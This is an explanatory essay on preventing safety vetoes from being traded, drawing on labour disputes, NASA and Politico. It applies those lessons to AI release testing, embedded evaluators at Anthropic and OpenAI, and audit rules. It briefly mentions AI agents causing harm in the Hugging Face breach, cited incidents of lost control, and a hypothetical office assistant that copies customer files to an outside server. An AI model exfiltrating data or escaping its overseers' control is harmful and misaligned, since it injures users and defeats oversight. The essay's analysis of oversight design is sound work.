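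Later reviews gave the unions only partial support. The FAA could not establish that Southwest had pressed mechanics to sign off unfinished work, because the allegations were too general to investigate. But in February 2020 the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General faulted the FAA itself in *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks*. The report said FAA staff, from local inspectors to senior executives, had concerns about Southwest's safety culture, according to AviationPros' *'Parallels with Boeing's Situation'*. Southwest denied the allegations.

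Mechanics had therefore probably been leaving some faults unreported before February 2019. But long-standing pressure does not explain why the number of grounded aircraft more than tripled within a week of failed talks. The unions' best alternative explanation for the timing is that CBS broadcast mechanics' complaints on 4 February.

### American: what a judge could infer from statistics

American's mechanics belonged to two unions, the Transport Workers Union (TWU) and the International Association of Machinists (IAM), which had been negotiating jointly since 2015. The unions and the airline disagreed over pay, benefits and outsourcing. Fortune (2019) reported that when American sued on 20 May 2019, it said the average number of aircraft out of service at 7 a.m. had risen from 36 to 44 since early February. American Airlines (2019) estimated that the slowdown would disrupt the plans of another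 3,400 passengers a day in the summer. By mid-June, mechanics were taking an average of 61 aircraft out of service each day, according to American's figures in Skift.

In *American Airlines Inc v. Transport Workers Union of America, AFL-CIO* (2019), Judge John McBryde of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas issued a temporary order against the slowdown on 14 June and a permanent injunction on 12 August. The court relied heavily on a regression analysis, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. American's expert compared days before and after key events in the negotiations, allowing for factors such as weather, aircraft age, the number of flights and the number of faults pilots reported. Deferred repairs and grounded aircraft had both increased by more than chance could plausibly explain.

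The analysis was weaker on motive. On 4 February, one of the key dates, a TWU branch told members that it was time for American "to deliver the best contract". CBS broadcast its report the same day, so comparing the days before and after cannot separate the effect of the branch's message from that of the broadcast. McBryde thought it implausible that a seven-minute news item had caused the whole slowdown, but McMillan (2019) writes in a law review comment that participation grew rapidly after the broadcast.

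The work that mechanics stopped doing gave the judge better evidence. On 8 March an IAM official circulated a letter telling members to "stop all voluntary actions". At some airports, mechanics then became much less willing to make field trips, meaning trips to repair aircraft at places with no mechanics of their own. Declining these trips does not make anyone safer. Mechanics also put off more repairs than before, although someone newly worried about faults would want to fix them.

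| Evidence | If mechanics wanted a raise | If they had stopped overlooking faults |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption begins within days of failed talks | Expected | Coincidence, or a response to the CBS report |
| Many reports of trivial faults | Expected | Possible, if they now recorded everything |
| Refusals of field trips | Expected | Hard to explain |
| More reports of serious damage | Possible, if they looked harder | Expected |
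| Reports fall as soon as they have a contract | Expected | Hard to explain |

The unions denied wrongdoing. The court needed to find only that they had failed to make every reasonable effort to stop the slowdown, not that they had organised it. It also didn't matter whether the contract let mechanics turn down extra work, because the Railway Labor Act forbids them to use even that right collectively to apply pressure.

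In its *Final Judgment Containing Permanent Injunction* (2019), the court ordered the unions to take all reasonable steps to restore overnight productivity to its level in the same week of 2018. It also told them to stop officials and members from using phrases such as "work safe" as code for a slowdown. Notices to members about the injunction could not explain when refusing work might be appropriate. McBryde said that mechanics could still discuss safety and had the judgement to recognise a real danger. He added that the unions would not breach the order merely by missing the productivity target, as long as they tried to meet it.

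The choice of 2018 is questionable because of what the FAA found at American in 2015 and 2017. If managers were still discouraging reports in 2018, mechanics should have spent longer on some of the work counted in that year's productivity. NBC DFW reported that Bret Oestreich, the director of AMFA, which did not represent American's mechanics, told the public not to put their families on the airline's flights until a court lifted the June order. His warning went well beyond the evidence, since the order did not tell anyone to ignore a fault. American asked the court to make the two unions pay for hundreds of delays and cancellations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

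### Gateway Coal and the demand for objective evidence

The Supreme Court had dealt with a similar problem at a coal mine. On 15 April 1971 a worker at the Gateway mine in Pennsylvania noticed weak airflow. His foreman measured 11,000 cubic feet a minute instead of the usual 28,000. Part of the ventilation system had collapsed, which can let explosive methane build up. The company evacuated the mine and made repairs. Inspectors then found that three foremen had recorded normal airflow after the collapse.

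The miners first walked out over pay, after the company refused to pay about 100 of them for turning up because they had gone home that morning instead of waiting on the surface. After the false records came to light, the miners voted not to work unless the company suspended all three foremen, and it did. On 1 June it brought two of them back, and the miners struck again. The union refused arbitration, and the company went to court. The two foremen pleaded no contest to falsifying records and paid fines of $200 each.

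Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act protects people who stop work "in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions". An appeals court held that an honest belief in the danger was enough, reasoning that an arbitrator "is not staking his life" on the decision. In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. The union had agreed to arbitration, which implied a promise not to strike. To strike anyway, it needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of abnormally dangerous conditions. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that courts would otherwise have to speculate about workers' motives, and anyone who distrusted a colleague could walk out and demand his dismissal.

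Powell doubted that the false records alone would pass this test, but he did not have to decide, because the trial judge had ordered the miners back to work and suspended the foremen until a neutral arbitrator ruled. The suspension removed the alleged danger and the reason for the strike. The arbitrator later allowed both foremen to return.

The test excludes sincere but unsupported fears and general distrust of management. A bluff would also fail, however convincingly a union presented it, and so would a complaint about a missing row number, which endangers no one. But a union that wanted a raise and had found a real hazard might well pass, because its bad faith would be hard to prove.

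The test works less well when the employer controls the evidence. If that worker had not noticed the weak airflow, the company's books would have shown a normal morning, and miners who suspected otherwise would have had no evidence to show a judge. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, pointed out that workers had complained a year earlier that supervisors at the mine were not testing for gas. He thought the majority was wrong to dismiss the miners' concern as a general doubt about their supervisors. He seems right that the false entries were objective evidence about the foremen. They suggested that the next failure might go unreported, though they did not prove that the mine was dangerous on 1 June, when the airflow was normal.

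How strict the test should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 40 of every 100 safety stoppages concern a real danger. A strict test protects 25 of those 40 and wrongly protects 5 of the other 60. A good-faith test protects all 40 but also 50 of the 60. The strict test leaves 15 real dangers in place and avoids 45 needless stoppages, so it is better only if a neglected danger does less than three times the harm of a needless stoppage. In a mine, a neglected danger usually does far more harm than that. But a good-faith test would also encourage more bluffs. If a neglected danger were ten times as harmful as a needless stoppage, the strict test would still be better if the good-faith test led to more than 105 extra needless stoppages.

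The miners could instead have gone through their union safety committee, which their contract allowed to order everyone out of an area it believed to be in immediate danger. The company had to comply with such an order, but it could seek to have members who abused this power removed from the committee. The committee never used the power in this dispute. Powell saw the threat of removal as the only deterrent to unreasonable action, and the miners had bypassed it by voting as a whole branch.

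### Why objections to an AI release are harder to judge

Section 502 would offer little help to a tester who refused to prepare an AI model for release, because it covers danger at the employee's own place of work and a dangerous model mainly harms other people. Her objection is also less convincing because the danger is mainly to others. The miners were refusing to go underground themselves, and they lost wages while on strike. A mechanic who grounds an aircraft keeps his pay and was not going to fly in it, so his objection is weaker evidence of what he believes, unless he risks punishment for it. An AI tester is in much the same position, but she is easier to believe if, like Jacob Coxon, she gives up unvested equity.

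Miners and mine owners also had legal airflow minimums that neither side had set. Federal law required at least 9,000 cubic feet a minute, and Pennsylvania required 6,000. The company evacuated the mine even though the reduced flow of 11,000 met both standards, so a legal minimum does not settle every dispute, but it gives an arbitrator a starting point. No regulator sets a comparable threshold for most AI releases. AI companies write their own thresholds and can change them, as OpenAI did in 2026.

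American had daily records for a fleet of more than 900 aircraft, so its expert could describe a normal week. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, and each is different, so there is no normal rate of objections to compare with a sudden rise. Executives who suspected a tester of objecting as a bargaining tactic would have to rely on the timing of her objection or on her private messages.

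Her claim is also hard to check. A second mechanic can look at the same dent, but an AI model may do something dangerous in only one run out of 1,000. A colleague who repeated the test 1,000 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing the behavior, and might conclude that she had exaggerated. With 3,000 runs the chance would fall to 5%, but a company about to launch may not want to wait.

Some of the most useful warnings are about the people doing the checks, as the miners' complaint was. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach were describing careless supervision, not a particular model about to cause harm. A court applying the Gateway test would probably have treated their complaint as a generalised doubt until the breach provided the objective evidence.

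## Rules that keep a safety veto from being traded

The Gateway miners learned what counted as adequate evidence only after they went on strike and a judge ordered them back to work. An AI company that wants its testers to be able to stop a release can settle such questions in advance. It can limit the grounds for an objection, decide who hears disputes, and forbid testers to accept anything in exchange for their consent. Each rule below blocks a different step of hold-up, and each has a drawback.

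| Rule | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Veto only on named safety grounds | Openly demanding pay, jobs or control | Misses dangers nobody listed |
| Written evidence | Bluffing about a flaw | The company may hold the evidence |
| Only the board may override, giving reasons | Private deals with executives | Directors may know only what executives tell them |
| Deadline, then a neutral arbiter | Charging the company for lost time | The ruling may be poor, or come too late |
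| Independent pay and no side payments | Selling consent | Good testers may earn more elsewhere |
| One committee vote | Several people each charging for a signature | The company has fewer people to win over |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Bargaining in secret at outsiders' expense | The company controls their access |
| A right to refuse work or speak, without a veto | Using the launch as leverage | The company can release the model anyway |

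### Named grounds and written evidence

A tester who may refuse to sign off on a release for any reason can hold out for a promotion. If she may object only on listed grounds, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks or its tendency to exceed its authority, she can't openly ask for anything else. She could still invent a listed danger, so the company would also need her to put the objection in writing and state which tests she ran, what the model did, and what fix would satisfy her. Naming the fix at the start makes it harder for her to ask for more once the company has made it.

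No list of grounds for a veto will be complete. The faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market might not have met OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. A company could add a catch-all ground for other serious dangers but allow only a short delay on it, so that staff would gain little leverage by inventing a danger.

A more serious problem with the evidence rule is that the company controls the logs, computing time and model access a tester needs to prove her case. The Supreme Court's objective-evidence test had the same weakness in coal mines. At NASA, a similar demand for proof contributed to the loss of a space shuttle.

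### NASA's technical authority

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe without the pictures.

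The investigators also criticised NASA for letting the managers responsible for the shuttle programme's cost and schedule waive its technical requirements. They recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements, have sole power to waive them, and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Programme managers would then have little to offer its engineers in return for a waiver, because they would not control the engineers' budgets or careers.

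NASA had set up such an authority by 2005. Michael Griffin, who became the agency's administrator that year, then reorganised the authority around the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. Under the rules that followed, engineering, safety and medical authorities have funding separate from the projects they check. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, the dispute goes up through management, ultimately to the administrator. When a decision puts people's lives at risk, those people or their representatives must also consent.

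The arrangement faced a public test in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery launched. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might break off another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, partly because a delay would have crowded later flights into the years before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The two men recorded their objections on the flight-readiness certificate but did not press them further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

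The safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right, because a launch with a 1% chance of disaster also usually ends well. But everyone knew who had accepted the risk and why, and Griffin could not have said afterwards that nobody had warned him. Because he could override Scolese and O'Connor, they also had little to bargain with. An executive who can overrule an objection needs consent only to avoid explaining why he overruled it, so he will concede no more than that is worth to him.

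At an AI company, the chief executive usually has too much at stake in the launch to fill Griffin's role, so the board is a better place for the power to override. Directors would need to read the tester's own file, because a summary from executives could leave out whatever worried her. They might also have to withhold technical details from their published reasons until the company had fixed the flaw, since attackers could use those details.

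It also helped that NASA had no shareholders, flew the shuttle only a few times a year, and had astronauts who knew the danger and could decline to fly. An AI company can't ask millions of users for that kind of consent.

### Politico's AI tools and the slow arbiter

Journalists at the news company Politico had no veto over its AI tools, but they had a contract that a neutral arbiter could enforce. The contract, ratified in 2024, requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight and compliance with Politico's ethical standards when the company uses AI in newsgathering. This oversight clause does more for readers than the notice clause, which protects journalists' jobs.

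The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries put unedited AI coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of Politico's homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. The reports cited journalists' work, but no editor reviewed them. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had not provided the required notice or oversight. The summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected, and he found "glaring errors" in the reports. This is the winning union's account, but Press Gazette reported that Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision.

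The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled 15 months later, on 26 November 2025. In the meantime, Politico used Live Summaries again for the October 2024 debate. After the ruling, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy before Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. An AI model could be obsolete before a dispute this long is settled.

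A faster arbiter would help, but the rules must also specify whether the product stays on sale until the arbiter decides. Executives gain by dragging out the case if sales continue, while a suspension lets staff file a weak complaint and demand concessions for dropping it, much as German works councils can exploit a slow conciliation board. A short suspension followed by a ruling within days would limit both tactics, although few arbiters could understand a new AI model that quickly.

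Because the remedy was negotiated, the union could also have let the tools continue in return for higher pay or a promise of no layoffs. It insisted on closing them, and there is no public sign that it gave anything up or got anything else. If an arbiter could have ordered the remedy directly, the union would not have had the opportunity to make such a trade.

Other unions have won similar clauses. In *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America’s Workplace AI Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) reports that 85 to 90 NewsGuild contracts have AI provisions. He also describes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA's rules on digital replicas, which cover both consent and compensation. An actor can reasonably sell consent to the use of their own likeness, but a tester who sold a safety veto would be selling protection that belongs to other people.

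### Pay, separate tables and committee votes

A ban on side payments addresses that problem directly, but it can be evaded. Volkswagen secretly paid its works council leader for about ten years, although German law forbade such favours. A useful ban would therefore have to cover promotions, research budgets and later job offers as well as cash, and someone outside the release team would need to see the tester's pay. The company could also pay testers in cash instead of shares and let a board committee decide their promotions. But a good tester who saw colleagues grow rich on their shares might move to a product team. Generous fixed pay would reduce this risk, though it would be hard to match the gains if the share price tripled.

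A union can separate safety from pay by negotiating them in separate talks. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, tried this in 2025 with an alliance of unions representing about 62,000 of its staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who observed the talks, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) that a dedicated group of managers and union representatives spent more than 150 hours on AI alone. The group's agreement survived a contentious negotiation over pay. Separate talks make it more awkward to trade safety for pay, but a trade is still possible because the same organisations have to approve both deals.

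The agreement created a task force of five labour and five management members, which can recommend changes to AI projects but not block them. Labour wanted to take part from the moment anyone identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers objected that many technology decisions were confidential and made throughout the organisation. AI companies would probably raise the same objection to a committee that wanted to see a model before its design was settled.

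A committee with a veto can still reduce hold-up. If a release needs two of three votes, no single member can stop it. In the earlier example of a safe release, the firm would then keep 70 of the 100 it earns, compared with 55 when three people each hold a separate veto.

A majority vote can be cheaper for the firm to buy than individual vetoes. Suppose a repair would cost the firm 35 and is worth 15 to each of three committee members. If each member had a veto, the firm would have to pay them more than 45 in total, so it would make the repair. With a majority vote, it could pay two of them slightly more than 15 each, about 30 in total, and skip the repair. A member who expected the other two to approve anyway might sell their vote for almost nothing. A secret ballot would stop the firm from checking that it got the votes it paid for. The committee could still publish its reasons without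 names.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even honest testers and directors work for the company, and people outside it have no part in the decision. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

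Both companies then tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. As late as 5 October they were seeking strict editorial control, but by 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

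A week later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, was starting work. OpenAI named its four assessors in November. Their terms vary a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
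| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

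METR has the strongest terms of Anthropic's outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's newer evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

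OpenAI's terms are weakest before a release, when they matter most. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a non-profit, may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it, so the public could not read those findings before a launch. But the complete findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise disagreements with the committee directly. This gives directors a source of information that executives do not control.

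Critics still think OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It has also conceded that METR's first assessment will be narrower than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the concession appears in OpenAI's own announcement.

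Evaluators can also have business interests at stake. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they evaluate. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

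Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but it wants access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. The two plan a deeper assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI could reward a mild report with better access next time. That reward would not appear in either organization's accounts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, and Transluce intends to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would make such a deal harder to hide.

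Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release, and nobody has yet reported an evaluator delaying one. A company could give the findings more weight, without giving evaluators a veto, by forbidding a launch until the board has answered them in writing. It would also need to set the evaluators a deadline, or they could delay the launch by submitting their findings late.

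Testing early also helps keep a veto from being traded. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because agents can do harm while a company is still training them or using them internally, as they did at Hugging Face. A company that learns of a flaw halfway through development has spent less, usually has cheaper repairs available, and is in less of a hurry, so anyone who objects then can demand less in return for dropping the objection.

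### Audit laws

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, but not a legal duty. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder describes as transparency bills. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and for an agency that could block or withdraw a model.

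An audit published after a launch can embarrass the company and help people sue it. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But an audit can prevent harm from a launch only if the company must wait for it or someone with the power to stop the launch reads it in time.

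An agency that could block models would at least represent people outside the company, but it might use its leverage for purposes other than safety, as the Pentagon did in its contract dispute with Anthropic. Like any tester with a veto, it would need to block models only on named grounds and publish its reasons.

### A right to refuse without a veto

The simplest way to stop staff from trading away a veto is not to give them one. A tester who can only decline to work on a model, or tell outsiders about it, has no control over the launch unless she is very hard to replace. Like whistleblower law, the right to refuse that DeepMind's organisers want would help a conscientious employee keep her job. If many colleagues refused together, they could still slow a launch. But fixing the model would protect outsiders much better than these rights do.

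A company can also buy its employees' silence, as OpenAI's old exit agreements showed. A right to speak therefore protects the public only if employees cannot sign it away.

### One release under two sets of rules

Imagine a company that plans to launch an AI office assistant on 1 June. On 20 May a tester finds that it copied a customer's files to an outside server in 6 of 3,000 test runs. A repair would take six weeks and cost the company $20 million. Without the repair, the expected harm to users is $40 million. The tester sincerely wants the repair, but she would give it up for a large enough reward.

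Under the first set of rules, she has an open veto. She can refuse to sign for any reason, and the chief executive can negotiate with her in private. He offers her a promotion and shares worth much less than $20 million. She signs on 25 May, the launch goes ahead on time, and users never hear about the flaw.

Under the second set of rules, she sits on a three-member panel whose members receive fixed cash pay. The panel can stop a launch by majority vote on named grounds. She files her evidence on 20 May. A colleague repeats the test with similar results, and on 25 May the panel votes two to one to hold the launch. The chief executive asks the board to override the panel because a rival is launching in June. An embedded evaluator confirms to the directors that the logs show the same transfers. The directors have until 30 May to accept the delay or publish their reasons for releasing an assistant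 they know leaks files. Most boards would probably accept the delay. If the directors did override the panel, users would still be in danger, but they could read the reasons and keep the assistant away from their files.

If the board accepts the delay, the company loses $20 million and users avoid $40 million of expected harm. The second set of rules would do worse if the tester had seen only one transfer and could not reproduce it.

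| What the tester has | Open veto | Panel with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Six transfers in 3,000 runs | The company buys her consent | The board probably delays the launch for a repair |
| One transfer that she cannot repeat | She can hold the launch, or sell her consent | The panel probably lets the launch go ahead |
| No flaw, but a wish for promotion | She can delay the launch until she gets it | The panel rejects her objection |

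The middle row gives the main objection to all these limits. An executive who wants to ignore a sound warning can say that the danger is not on the list, that the evidence is thin or that the deadline has passed. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing were right but could not prove it, so rules written only to catch opportunists would still have let managers dismiss their concerns.

Requiring less evidence for a short delay than for a long one would help. Suppose any panel member could pause the launch once for five days, at a cost of $2 million, and the launch team had to supply the logs and computing time she asked for. If five days were enough to settle whether the flaw was real, the pause would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real flaw was above 10%, because a repair saves users $20 million more than it costs the company. A tester who only wanted a promotion could also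 call a pause, but the company would gain at most $2 million by avoiding it, and the ban on side payments would still apply.

The deadlines also need a default that does not reward executives for stalling. If the launch team has not handed over the logs after five days, the launch should wait until it does. If the team has cooperated and the tester still has no evidence of a problem, the launch should go ahead. She may still be right, in which case the open veto would have protected users better, provided she turned down every offer. But a company cannot reliably know in advance which testers would refuse.

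Executives could also escape the limits by rewriting them, as Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own safety policies in 2026. A company could require the board to approve any change to the panel's powers, publish its reasons, and apply the change only to models whose testing has not yet begun.
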